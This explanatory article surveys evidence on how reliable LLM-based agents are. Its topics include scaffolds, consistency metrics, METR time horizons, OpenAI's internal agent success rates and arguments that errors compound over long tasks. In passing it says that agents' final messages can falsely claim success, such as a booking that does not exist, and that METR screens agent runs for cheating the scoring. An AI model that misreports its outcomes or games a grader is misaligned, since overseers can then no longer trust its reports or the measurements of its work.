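# Reliability Limits of LLM-Based Agents and the Evidence That Bears on Them

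## What is an LLM agent, and what would it mean for its reliability to have a ceiling?

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that takes in text and predicts what text comes next. An LLM-based agent is an LLM combined with ordinary software that runs it in a loop, gives it tools and carries out the actions it proposes. Agents now write and test code, search the web, answer customers and change records in company databases. They also fail, sometimes on a task they completed an hour earlier. Some researchers trace these failures to flaws that no engineering can remove, which would put a ceiling on how reliable an agent can be. Others expect better software around the model to keep making failures rarer. Much of the disagreement arises because people mean different things by "agent" and "ceiling".

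The software around the model is called a scaffold or a harness. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a 2026 textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, defines an agentic LLM as an LLM plus a harness. Anthropic treats the two terms as synonyms in *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, while *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses "scaffold" only for the part that gives the model its tools and services. The broad sense is more useful for thinking about reliability, because any of this software can cause or catch an error. In that sense, the scaffold is everything except the model: prompts, tools, memory, checks, retries and the rules for when to stop.

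### One agent, step by step

In *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?*, Aghzal, Geva and colleagues (2026) ran a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, as an agent on live websites. One task was to find a 2022 Tesla Model 3 on the used-car retailer CarMax's site.

The model works only with text, so the scaffold turns the page into text. It writes a simplified outline of the page and then a list of the actions available there, such as clicking the "Shop" link in the header. It puts the task above these, along with instructions to reply with one short thought and one action from the list, in a format that a program can read. All of this must fit in the context window, the text a model can take into account when it produces its next output.

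The model returns two lines. Suppose the action is a click on "Shop". The scaffold parses the line, finds the link and clicks it in a browser. The site loads a new page. The scaffold then builds a new prompt from the task, up to three of the most recent steps, the new page and a new list of actions, and calls the model again. A run ends after at most ten actions.

The model contributes only those two lines to each step. It keeps nothing between calls, so if the agent at step six has lost track of something it saw at step one, the cause is the three-step memory, which is a design choice in the scaffold. In the CarMax run that Aghzal and colleagues describe, the error came from the model. Instead of clicking "Shop", it proposed typing into a search box that was not on the list. This is a hallucination, output that refers to something absent as if it were real. A few lines of code in the scaffold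 could have checked the action against the list and rejected it, but the agent would still have needed a correct action to take.

Three formulas describe the same loop. At step t, the agent receives an observation x_t. The scaffold updates the history, h_t = u(h_{t−1}, x_t), and the model chooses an action, a_t = π(h_t, x_t). The environment E then changes, E_{t+1} = f(E_t, a_t), and produces the next observation. In this web agent, u is the rule that keeps three steps of history. An engineer can rewrite u in an afternoon, but changing π requires retraining the model or altering its internal computation.

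An agent's designers also choose what form its observations take. Anthropic reports that its browser agent works more efficiently from page text when summarising a Wikipedia article, but from screenshots when finding a laptop case on Amazon, where the full page text would be very long.

A trajectory is the complete record of a run, including the agent's observations, reasoning, actions and results. The agent's final message can be wrong about the outcome. For example, it may say it has booked a flight when the airline's database holds no reservation, so careful tests check the database.

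### Inside the model

Most current LLMs are transformers, a type of neural network introduced in 2017. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers called a vector. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, of which Qwen2.5-7B has 28.

In each layer, attention heads move information between positions in the text. A head scores how relevant each earlier token is to the current one, converts the scores into weights that add up to one, and brings over a weighted mix of the information at those positions. In the CarMax prompt, a head could carry information about the "Shop" link from the action list to the place where the model is writing its action. A layer has many heads, which can follow different relationships at once. The feed-forward part of the layer then processes each position separately.

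Each layer adds its result to the vector it receives. If h_ℓ is the vector after layer ℓ and F_ℓ is what the layer computes, then h_ℓ = h_{ℓ−1} + F_ℓ(h_{ℓ−1}). This running sum is called the residual stream. Because every layer reads from it and adds to it, researchers can do the same. The numbers the model computes as it runs are its activations.

After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The surrounding software usually draws one token at random according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again. This process, called sampling, is one reason an agent can succeed on one run and fail on the next with the same prompt. If the model gives "Shop" a probability of 0.9 and "Search" 0.1, about one run in ten will choose "Search" at that point, and every later page may differ too.

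### Four tools for studying activations

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain a network's behavior from its internal computation. Four of its tools matter for agents, and a story that psychologists use to test children helps explain two of them. In the story, Maxi leaves his chocolate in the blue cupboard, and someone moves it to the green one while he is away. The children are then asked where Maxi will look for it.

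A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read a property from a model's activations. They could run the model on many stories like Maxi's and train a probe to predict which cupboard the character thinks the object is in. If the probe works on new stories, the activations contain that information. The usual score is AUC, the probability that the probe ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, where 0.5 is chance. Van Duijn and colleagues caution that a powerful enough probe may learn the task by itself, and that a model may hold information it never uses.

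Steering addresses the second worry. Researchers take a direction in activation space, often one found by a probe, and add it to the residual stream while the model runs. If steering from "blue" towards "green" makes the model answer that Maxi will look in the green cupboard, the direction affects behaviour. The same steering can also make correct answers wrong, so a fair test counts those errors as well as the answers it corrects.

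Activation patching copies activations from one run of a model into another. For example, a model continues a sentence about where the Eiffel Tower is with "Paris", but continues with "Rome" if the Colosseum is named instead. Researchers can rerun the Colosseum sentence while overwriting one component's activations with those from the Eiffel Tower run. If the answer changes back to "Paris", that component carries the relevant information. The effect is measured as the share of the lost probability that the patch restores, (P_patched − P_corrupted) / (P_clean − P_corrupted). If "Paris" has probability 0.9 in the clean (Eiffel Tower) run, 0.1 in the corrupted (Colosseum) run and 0.7 after the patch, the patch restores 0.6 out of 0.8, or 75%.

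A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small second network meant to split a neural network's activations into parts that people can name. On the standard view, a network represents more concepts than its activations have dimensions, so single neurons respond to unrelated things. An SAE expands an activation vector x into a much longer list of features c, then rebuilds an approximation x̂ from that list. Training minimises ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖c‖₁, where the first term penalises poor reconstruction and the second penalises having many features active at once. One feature might be active only on text in a certain programming language. Nobody specifies the features in advance, so there is no guarantee of one for the concept a researcher cares about.

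### Accuracy and reliability

Accuracy is the share of attempts that succeed. An agent that fails predictably on certain tasks can have the same accuracy as one that fails at random, as Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. They break reliability into consistency, robustness, predictability and safety.

Two measures show the difference in consistency. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds. It suits work where a person or a test can pick out the good attempt, as with code. Pass^k, which Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) introduced in *τ-bench*, a test of customer-service agents, is the probability that all k attempts succeed. It suits work such as airline customer service, where an agent that applies the refund policy correctly in only one of eight tries is of little use.

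Suppose two agents each have 80% accuracy on 100 tasks. One, which we can call patchy, always solves the same 80 tasks and never solves the other 20. The other, which we can call erratic, has an independent 80% chance of solving any task on each attempt.

| Attempts (k) | Patchy: pass@k | Patchy: pass^k | Erratic: pass@k | Erratic: pass^k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 3 | 80% | 80% | 99.2% | 51.2% |
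| 8 | 80% | 80% | over 99.99% | 16.8% |

For the erratic agent, pass^k is 0.8^k and pass@k is 1 − 0.2^k. For the patchy agent, both are 0.8 for every k. Any other agent with 80% average success and independent attempts falls between these two on both measures. Which agent is better depends on the job. A company can learn which tasks the patchy agent fails and stop assigning them to it, but someone has to check every result from the erratic agent.

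Real agents fall in between. *E-Bench* (Zheng, Zou and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models on 323 tasks that require changes to the database of a simulated game, music service or meeting planner. Each model tried each task three times, and an attempt counted as a success only if the final database was exactly right. The model with the highest average, Kimi-K3, succeeded on 73.8% of attempts. It succeeded at least once on 87.6% of tasks (pass@3) and all three times on 58.8% (pass^3). If every task had been equally hard for it, those figures would have been near 98% and 40%. It failed all three attempts on about 12% of tasks, and on the remaining 29% it succeeded in about half its attempts.

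If an agent's true success rate on a task is 75%, the chance of three successes in a row is 0.75³, or about 42%. But a tester who sees 6 successes in 8 trials has only an estimate of the true rate, and cubing that estimate gives too high an answer on average. The unbiased method divides the number of ways to choose k trials from the c successes by the number of ways to choose k from all n trials, which here is 20/56, or about 36%. Yao and colleagues average this ratio over tasks. The matching estimator for pass@k is 1 minus the same ratio computed for failures. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) explains why using the estimated success rate directly to calculate pass@k gives too low an answer on average.

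### What a ceiling holds fixed

A ceiling is a level that reliability cannot exceed while something else stays the same. A claim that doesn't specify what stays the same is hard to test, because its defenders can dismiss any counterexample as a different kind of system.

A ceiling claim has the form R(m, s) ≤ c for every model m and scaffold s in a stated class, where R(m, s) is the reliability of m in s on some set of tasks. The claim is stronger when the class is wider, because any system in the class with reliability above c would refute it.

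The narrowest claim is about a single model, and even then the scaffold matters. Zheng and colleagues repeated their test with one extra tool, which let the agent write and run Python code, and changed nothing else. Claude Opus 4.8's average success rose from 68.8% to 81.1%, and its pass^3 from 50.8% to 68.7%. Swapping the whole scaffold can do more. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites scores for Claude Sonnet 4.5 of 68% and 34% on the same coding benchmark under two different scaffolds. The effect can also be smaller. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) cites a benchmark where scores spanned 4.9 points across five scaffolds around one model, and 16.8 points across twelve models in one scaffold. The size of the effect depends on which scaffolds one compares. A benchmark score describes one pairing of model and scaffold, so it is a rough lower bound on what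 the model can achieve and sets no upper limit on what it could achieve in a better scaffold.

A claim about the transformer architecture covers every model of that design, whatever its size or training data. The computer scientist Yann LeCun made such a claim in 2022. As van Duijn and colleagues report it, he holds that models that generate text token by token lack, in principle, world models (internal models that predict what an action will lead to), and that AI needs a different architecture. Observed failures are weak evidence for such a general claim. Van Duijn and colleagues describe models that learned from taxi rides in Manhattan and predicted the next turn almost perfectly, although the street map implied by their predictions was full of impossible streets. But in the same study, a model that learned the board game Othello from randomly generated games passed the tests of coherence.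 This suggests that the taxi result was due in large part to the training data, and a transformer can be trained on more data.

Some claims are wider still and apply to any learned language model. Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, prove in a formal setting that no computable language model can learn every computable function, so any model used as a general problem solver will hallucinate on some inputs, however well it is trained. But a model that hallucinates on some inputs could still be 99.9999% reliable. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) accepts the theorem but argues that the probability of hallucination can be made negligible. A ceiling matters in practice only if there is an error floor, an error rate well above zero that remains however much size, training or computation grows.

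The strongest claim covers any model in any scaffold. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) makes a narrower one, a bound that holds for every architecture and scale but only while the available information stays fixed. The paper defines a "reliability ceiling" as the share of the uncertainty about the right output that the visible input can resolve. Suppose a user with two favourite restaurants asks an agent to book "the usual restaurant". If nothing in the prompt favours either one, even the largest model can only guess. A scaffold that looks up past bookings removes the problem, and the paper proves that added context raises the ceiling.

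Arbuzov and Mosbacker (2026), in *The Architecture of Errors*, get closer to a universal claim by widening the set of tasks. They argue that across all possible tasks, tools and standards of judgement, new kinds of failure can appear without end, and no finite set of fixes can keep the error within bounds for all of them. They also argue that within a limited domain, such as customer support or contract extraction, the same few kinds of failure keep recurring. Their impossibility result therefore applies to an agent that has to do everything, which companies don't ask of their agents. Anyone claiming a ceiling has to specify the tasks it applies to, as well as the models and scaffolds.

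Anyone claiming a ceiling must also specify whether it applies to single attempts or to the whole system. The erratic agent succeeds on 80% of single attempts. With a verifier (a program, model or person that checks results) that never errs and a scaffold that can undo failed attempts, the system succeeds 99.2% of the time in up to three tries, without any change to the model. The patchy agent stays at 80% however many times it tries. Retries also don't help when nobody can tell a good result from a bad one, or when the first attempt did something irreversible, such as sending money. On E-Bench, a perfect verifier with clean restarts would have raised Kimi-K3's score from 73.8% to 87.6% in three tries. A fourth or fifth try might solve some of the remaining tasks, but any that the model can never solve in that scaffold would require a different tool, more information or a better model.

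## How reliable are agents at the end of 2026?

Agents are far more accurate than they were in 2024, but their reliability has risen more slowly and less evenly. On benchmarks, the best agents succeed about half the time on software tasks that would take a skilled person a working day or more. OpenAI estimates that agents working without help inside the company finish slightly fewer than half of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. These findings are compatible because they concern different tasks and define success differently, but they lead to very different expectations about what agents can do alone.

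### Twelve measures of reliability

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 general-assistant tasks that involve browsing the web, handling files and reasoning over several steps. The other benchmark was the airline customer service part of τ-bench, where agents change bookings and issue refunds. The team used only the 26 of its 50 tasks that had passed an earlier check for errors. They used one scaffold for each benchmark.

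Each agent tried each task five times. The researchers set the sampling temperature to zero for models that allowed it, which makes a model pick its most probable token each time. Any remaining variation between those models' runs has other sources, such as small rounding differences when a server handles many requests at once.

The team calculated twelve metrics, each on a scale from 0 to 1. Four concern consistency, and the most important of these is outcome consistency. For a single task it is

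C = (2p̂ − 1)²

where p̂ is the share of runs that succeed. An agent that succeeds in four runs out of five has p̂ = 0.8 and scores 0.6², or 0.36. Three out of five gives 0.04. Five out of five gives 1, and so does none out of five, because an agent that always fails is perfectly consistent. An agent's score on a benchmark is the average over tasks.

The first version of the paper used a different formula, which didn't work for pass-or-fail results. It gave the four-out-of-five task a score of −0.25, which the software raised to 0, and every other task where the runs disagreed also ended up with 0. The outcome consistency figures in that version are therefore too low. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the team's online dashboard, explains the mistake and uses the corrected formula.

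The other three consistency metrics compare runs by the types of action an agent takes, the order in which it takes them, and how much time and money it spends.

Robustness is accuracy under a disturbance divided by normal accuracy, capped at 1. The researchers made tools fail at random with a probability of 0.2, changed the format of the tools and their data (for instance, by renaming fields), and had GPT-4o reword each instruction five ways without changing its meaning. An agent whose accuracy drops from 80% to 72% on the reworded instructions scores 0.9.

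To measure predictability, the researchers asked each agent after each task how confident it was that it had succeeded. Calibration compares that confidence with the results, so an agent that reports 80% confidence should succeed 80% of the time. Discrimination, the AUC of the confidence scores, measures how well the scores separate successes from failures. An agent that succeeds on 80% of tasks and reports 80% confidence on all of them is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence scores can't be used to identify the failures. The third metric, the Brier score, reflects both calibration and discrimination. It is 1 minus the average squared difference between the stated confidence and the result, where success counts as 1 and failure as 0.

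To measure safety, Rabanser and colleagues had a language model check the records for broken rules, such as an unauthorised change to a booking or a refund of the wrong amount. Compliance is the share of tasks without a violation. The harm score is 1 minus the average severity of the violations, where low, medium and high severity count as 0.25, 0.5 and 1. They leave safety out of their overall reliability score because an average would hide a rare disaster.

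The scores for four Google models show what changed between generations. The figures are averages over the two benchmarks.

| | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 52.8% | 80.0% | 62.2% | 79.1% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.73 | 0.85 | 0.69 | 0.81 |
| Consistency in order of actions | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| All consistency metrics | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.78 |
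| Robustness to rewording | 0.76 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| Calibration | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.81 |
| Discrimination | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| Compliance | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| Overall reliability | 0.73 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.84 |

Calibration and safety improved, as they did for recent models in general, but discrimination got worse. Gemini 3.5 Flash scores 0.54 on discrimination, which means its reported confidence separates its successes from its failures little better than chance. A scaffold that passes doubtful cases to a person therefore can't rely on the agent's reported confidence to select them. Across all the models, discrimination generally rose on τ-bench but not on GAIA.

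Consistency is harder to judge. Rabanser and colleagues conclude that it has improved little, and the combined scores in the table support this, but outcome consistency rose by 0.12 in both pairs of Google models. With five runs per task, a score of 0.69 means that between 32% and 48% of tasks had mixed results. At 0.81, between 20% and 30% did, a difference that a customer would notice. The combined scores rose less partly because the newer models vary more in the order of their actions, which matters to an auditor but may not matter to a customer who only wants the right refund.

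Outcome consistency also has to be read together with accuracy, because an agent can score high by consistently failing. The least accurate agent on the tracker succeeds on 16.7% of attempts and has an outcome consistency of 0.80, almost the same as Gemini 3.1 Pro's.

The paper's main finding is that accuracy rose substantially over 24 months while overall reliability rose only slightly. Princeton reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 76.2% accuracy on GAIA, up from 52.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, while overall reliability rose from 0.78 to 0.82. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable on GAIA than the models they replaced. Reliability rose slowly partly because robustness makes up a third of the score, and even the three agents with accuracy below 30% already score between 0.92 and 0.95 on robustness, which leaves little room for improvement in that third.

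Some detailed results are more useful to engineers than the overall score. Most agents handled tool failures well, but many did worse when the same request was worded differently. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a larger model can solve a problem in more ways and doesn't always use the same one. The most common violation in the airline tasks was a wrong charge or refund, which looks easier to fix than most failures because a scaffold can check the amount with ordinary arithmetic.

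The study's two benchmarks cover only a small part of what agents do, and a different scaffold could give a different reliability profile. Testing at temperature zero may also overstate the agents' consistency, since many models are most accurate at higher temperatures, where their runs vary more. The newest models in the study date from mid-2026, before Google's Gemini 4.

Newer models may well be more accurate, but even an agent that scores near 100% when it tries each task once can fail some of those tasks when it repeats them. If an agent had an independent 97% chance of success on each attempt at a task, it would succeed five times in a row only about 86% of the time.

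### How long a task can an agent complete?

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, rates agents by how long their tasks would take a person, which puts a five-minute fix and a two-day project on one scale. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can score the results. For most tasks, METR pays skilled professionals, who average about five years of relevant experience, to do the work, and takes the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed. For the rest, it uses estimates or times from quality checks.

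Each agent then gets six runs at each task. Software and human reviewers look for runs where the agent cheated the scoring, and METR fits a curve to the corrected results. The curve can be written as

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the human time for the task, h is the agent's 50% time horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the formula gives 50%. The 80% horizon is h divided by 4^(1/β). If β is 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon. If β is 0.66, it is about an eighth.

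A 50% horizon of two hours means that an agent succeeds about half the time on average across tasks that take people two hours, but its success rate can vary widely between those tasks. METR's GPT-5 agent had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. The horizon measures how long the tasks take people, not how long the agent works, and agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

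The 50% horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, according to the original data in METR (2026), which introduced the current version of the task suite. Growth has since sped up. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, puts the horizon at about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about twelve hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which was released two and a half months later.

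But the twelve-hour figure has a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. At one doubling every four months, agents would take over a year to go from the bottom of that range to the top. The interval is wide because the strongest agents now solve nearly everything in the suite, and few long tasks remain to tell them apart. METR had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more. When it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it also warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

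METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also states in its full title that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. The update adds much longer tasks and some open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which gives a doubling time of about four months and says that some capabilities are still improving exponentially.

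The models did worse on tasks that require judgement. METR asked them to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America. The models also scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. One likely reason is that developers train models by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts and works best when a program can check success immediately, as in coding and mathematics. It may take months to find out whether a research direction was a good choice. A time horizon measured on checkable tasks is therefore a poor guide to how well models do work that requires judgement.

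METR's curve also has a statistical problem, because it assumes that every doubling of human time makes a task harder for an AI by the same amount. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) tests that assumption on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. It estimates each task's difficulty from which systems solved it, and replaces the straight line between log time and difficulty with a spline, a flexible curve made of joined pieces. The resulting curve is close to a straight line for most task lengths but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a 30-minute task in this suite is hardly more difficult for an AI than a 2-minute one. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

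At short horizons, a slight change in an agent's ability can move the estimate a long way. Some of the early doublings therefore required little improvement, which weakens any trend line that runs through the flat stretch. Comparisons between today's best agents aren't affected, because their 50% horizons are well beyond 30 minutes.

### Agents at work inside OpenAI and Google

The tasks in METR's suite are self-contained and have clear instructions and results that a program can check. Much real work has none of these features. OpenAI's post *Research acceleration* (September 2026) was an early attempt to measure success on the tasks that researchers inside an AI company give to their coding agents. An AI classifier judged the outcomes, and OpenAI grouped the tasks by the estimated time a person would need. It left out tasks with uncertain outcomes.

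Success rates generally rose between January and July, but over six months more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one human intervention. In the same post, OpenAI announced that it had built an automated "research intern", which it defines as a system that can carry out, "under human direction", well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

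OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, published in November, reports how often agents completed tasks without human intervention. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), agents finished 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks in October, up from 23% in March. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed what they give to agents, so the increase doesn't measure ability alone. The figures understate progress if researchers hand over harder work as agents improve, but overstate it if researchers have learned which jobs agents do well.

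Success rates varied widely by type of work. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded alone on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but on only 25% of those that involved writing code to run and serve models. The remaining 75% includes any task that the agent finished after a researcher stepped in once, so Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, goes too far in saying that agents failed 75% of such tasks.

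In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares the OpenAI data, and similar data from Google's model card for Gemini 4 Argon, with forecasts based on benchmarks. Naam converts models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks, into METR-style horizons. At 80% success, the converted horizons for matching models are 33 times the horizon in OpenAI's internal data and 41 times the one in Google's. For the best models as of 1 September, the conversion gives an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure of about 12 minutes and 177 times Google's figure of about 9 minutes.

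OpenAI's published success rates allow a rough check. If we place the two groups of tasks at the geometric middle of their ranges, about 2.8 and 5.7 hours, and draw METR's curve through the October results, it crosses 50% at about 2.2 hours and 80% at about 16 minutes. The curve rests on only two points, and 16 minutes is far outside the range they cover, but it is close to Naam's 12 minutes. The same calculation for March gives about 51 minutes at 50% and 13 minutes at 80%. So the 50% horizon more than doubled in seven months while the 80% horizon barely increased, which fits Naam's claim that the internal 80% horizon is growing much more slowly than the forecasts predict.

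Naam takes this as evidence that the benchmark charts badly mislead people about what AI can do and how fast it is improving. METR's own account of its method is more modest than the forecasts. It expects horizons to differ by orders of magnitude across economically valuable tasks, and it has found that agents do worse on messy tasks and when people judge the whole result instead of running automatic tests. A 33-fold gap is consistent with that account, but it is a serious problem for anyone who assumes that a benchmark horizon of several hours means an agent can be left alone for that long.

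Some of the gap may come from the way each side measures time. METR's testers are new to the code they work on, and METR says its times probably overestimate what an expert would need. If OpenAI's estimates assume a researcher who knows the project, the same job would count as several hours on METR's scale and perhaps one on OpenAI's. The definitions of success also differ, since a colleague who asks one question during an afternoon's work hasn't failed. Horizons of 9 and 12 minutes also fall in the range where Fithian found that difficulty barely rises with task length. If the same is true of real research tasks, a small improvement could lift those horizons to half an hour and cut Naam's ratios by more than half.

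Naam lists three objections from critics. One is that the ECI may not be the best basis for the comparison. This objection has some merit, because the benchmark side of each ratio is converted from other scores, not measured, and 26.7 hours is well beyond the point where METR considers its own suite reliable. Another is that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google. Naam says Anthropic hasn't released data detailed enough to test this. But such a lead couldn't explain the ratios of 33 and 41, which compare OpenAI's and Google's data with estimates for matching models.

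The remaining objection is that some of the tasks may be impossible. A researcher might ask an agent to find a bug that doesn't exist, or to make a method work that can't work. Impossible tasks lower an 80% horizon much more than a 50% horizon. If 15% of tasks are impossible, an agent has to complete 94% of the possible ones to reach 80% overall. If more than 20% are impossible, no agent can reach 80% at any length.

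We can estimate how much of the gap this explains by assuming that some share of the tasks is impossible, removing those tasks from OpenAI's figures, and repeating the calculation. We use the same share for both task lengths and both months.

| Share of tasks assumed impossible | 50% horizon, March | 50% horizon, October | 80% horizon, March | 80% horizon, October |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |
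| 15% | 1.1 hours | 3.5 hours | 17 minutes | 34 minutes |
| 30% | 1.5 hours | 5.7 hours | 25 minutes | 1.3 hours |

The objection affects the trend more than the size of the gap. If no tasks were impossible, the 80% horizon barely grew between March and October. If 15% were impossible, it doubled, and if 30% were, it tripled. So the apparent stagnation at 80%, the most striking part of Naam's case, could be due to a modest share of impossible tasks.

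But impossible tasks would explain only part of the gap. Naam's ratio of 33 implies a benchmark-based horizon of about 6.6 hours for the OpenAI models, and even if 30% of tasks were impossible, the internal figure would be only a fifth of that. The impossible share also couldn't be 30% for every type of work, because agents succeeded on 79% of monitoring tasks. The rest of the gap must come from other differences between the two measurements, from errors in the conversion, or from agents being less reliable in real work than on benchmarks. To separate these explanations, OpenAI or Google could ask researchers to attempt a random sample of the tasks that agents failed, under the same conditions and without help.

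## Do small errors compound until long tasks become impossible?

If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and a task takes 70 steps, it will finish without a mistake only about half the time. At 200 steps its chance is 13%, and at 500 it is under 1%. In general, an agent that gets each step right with probability p completes n steps with probability p^n, which shrinks towards zero as n grows, for any p below 1. On this argument, even rare errors on short tasks are enough to rule out long ones.

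The best-known version of this argument is Yann LeCun's, which concerns tokens instead of actions. *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* (Miranda, 2026) traces it to his 2022 position paper. LeCun argues that if every token has a probability e of taking the answer off course, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)^n. He concludes that autoregressive models, which generate text one token at a time, are "doomed". He repeated this at a New York University seminar in September 2025, according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*.

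The algebra is right, so the argument depends on its assumptions. Miranda lists three: e is the same at every position, errors are independent, and an answer that has gone wrong never recovers. *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* (Sawtell-Rickson, 2025) reports that LeCun, in a 2024 interview, called independence a strong assumption. The assumption of no recovery is the least realistic for agents. A coding agent can write a faulty line, run the program, read the error message and fix the line. It can't recover so easily if it has deleted the only copy of a file.

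Even if all three assumptions hold, *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) points out that when accuracy per step is already high, a small improvement greatly lengthens the tasks an agent can complete. The number of steps it can complete with probability s is ln(s)/ln(p), where p is its accuracy per step. At 99% accuracy, an agent has an even chance of completing 69 steps, and at 99.9%, 693 steps. This improvement of less than one percentage point would hardly show on a benchmark of short tasks, but it makes the feasible task ten times longer. Long tasks therefore stay out of reach only if something stops accuracy per step from rising.

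### Three curves for the same agent

The philosopher Toby Ord, in *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025), applied the same idea to METR's data on how success falls with task length. He used survival analysis, which studies how long things last before they fail. Its central quantity is the hazard rate, which here is the chance of failing in the next minute of a task, measured in human working time, given no failure so far.

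Ord's starting assumption was a constant hazard rate. Success then falls like the radioactivity of a sample, and the 50% horizon T₅₀ is the half-life:

S(t) = 2^(−t/T₅₀)

Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent with a 50% chance of finishing one day's work has a 25% chance of finishing two days' work. Setting S(t) to 0.99 and solving for t gives a 99% horizon of T₅₀ × ln(0.99)/ln(0.5), or about 1/69 of the 50% horizon, T₅₀. For an agent with a 50% horizon of two hours, the 99% horizon is 104 seconds.

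Under this model, the 80% horizon should also be 0.32 times the 50% horizon. METR's figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model at the time, were 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25. Ord considered that close enough, given the noise in the data.

Gus Hamilton then fitted the next simplest curve, the Weibull distribution, which adds a shape parameter k:

S(t) = 2^(−(t/T₅₀)^k)

The hazard rate is constant if k is 1. It falls as tasks get longer if k is below 1 and rises if k is above 1, as it does for ageing machines. The 99% horizon becomes T₅₀ × 0.0145^(1/k). If k is 0.6, the two-hour agent's 99% horizon is about 6 seconds.

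METR's own curve is log-logistic and puts the 99% horizon at T₅₀ × (1/99)^(1/β), where T₅₀ is the 50% horizon and β is the slope. For an agent with a 50% horizon of two hours and a slope of 1, the 99% horizon is 73 seconds. With that slope, the hazard rate falls steadily as task length increases. The table compares the three curves for an agent with the same two-hour horizon.

| Curve | 99.9% horizon | 99% horizon | 80% horizon | Success on 8-hour tasks |
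|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 10 seconds | 104 seconds | 39 minutes | 6% |
| Weibull, k = 0.6 | 0.1 seconds | 6 seconds | 18 minutes | 20% |
| Log-logistic, β = 1 | 7 seconds | 73 seconds | 30 minutes | 20% |

Hamilton's estimates of k were between about 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models, and 0.37 for people. Ord changed his mind because every model's estimate was significantly below 1. In February 2026, he wrote in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that agents probably don't have a constant hazard rate. If the rate declines during a task, agents do better than his half-life model predicts on tasks beyond their 50% horizon, and worse on tasks well below it.

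The falling hazard is therefore a disadvantage for anyone who needs 99% reliability, and the size of the disadvantage depends on k. Within Hamilton's range of k for models, the two-hour agent's 99% horizon could be anywhere from 6 to 65 seconds.

Ord also notes that k has changed little as models have improved. Progress has come from changes in the Weibull's other parameter, which lower the hazard rate by the same factor at every task length. This stretches the curve, so the 99% horizon grows at the same rate as the 50% horizon but remains much shorter. At the recent pace of one doubling every four months, the 99% horizon would reach two hours about two years after the 50% horizon if the hazard rate is constant, and about three years and five months after it if the curve is a Weibull with k = 0.6. On either curve, reliability at a given task length can get arbitrarily close to 100% as models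 improve.

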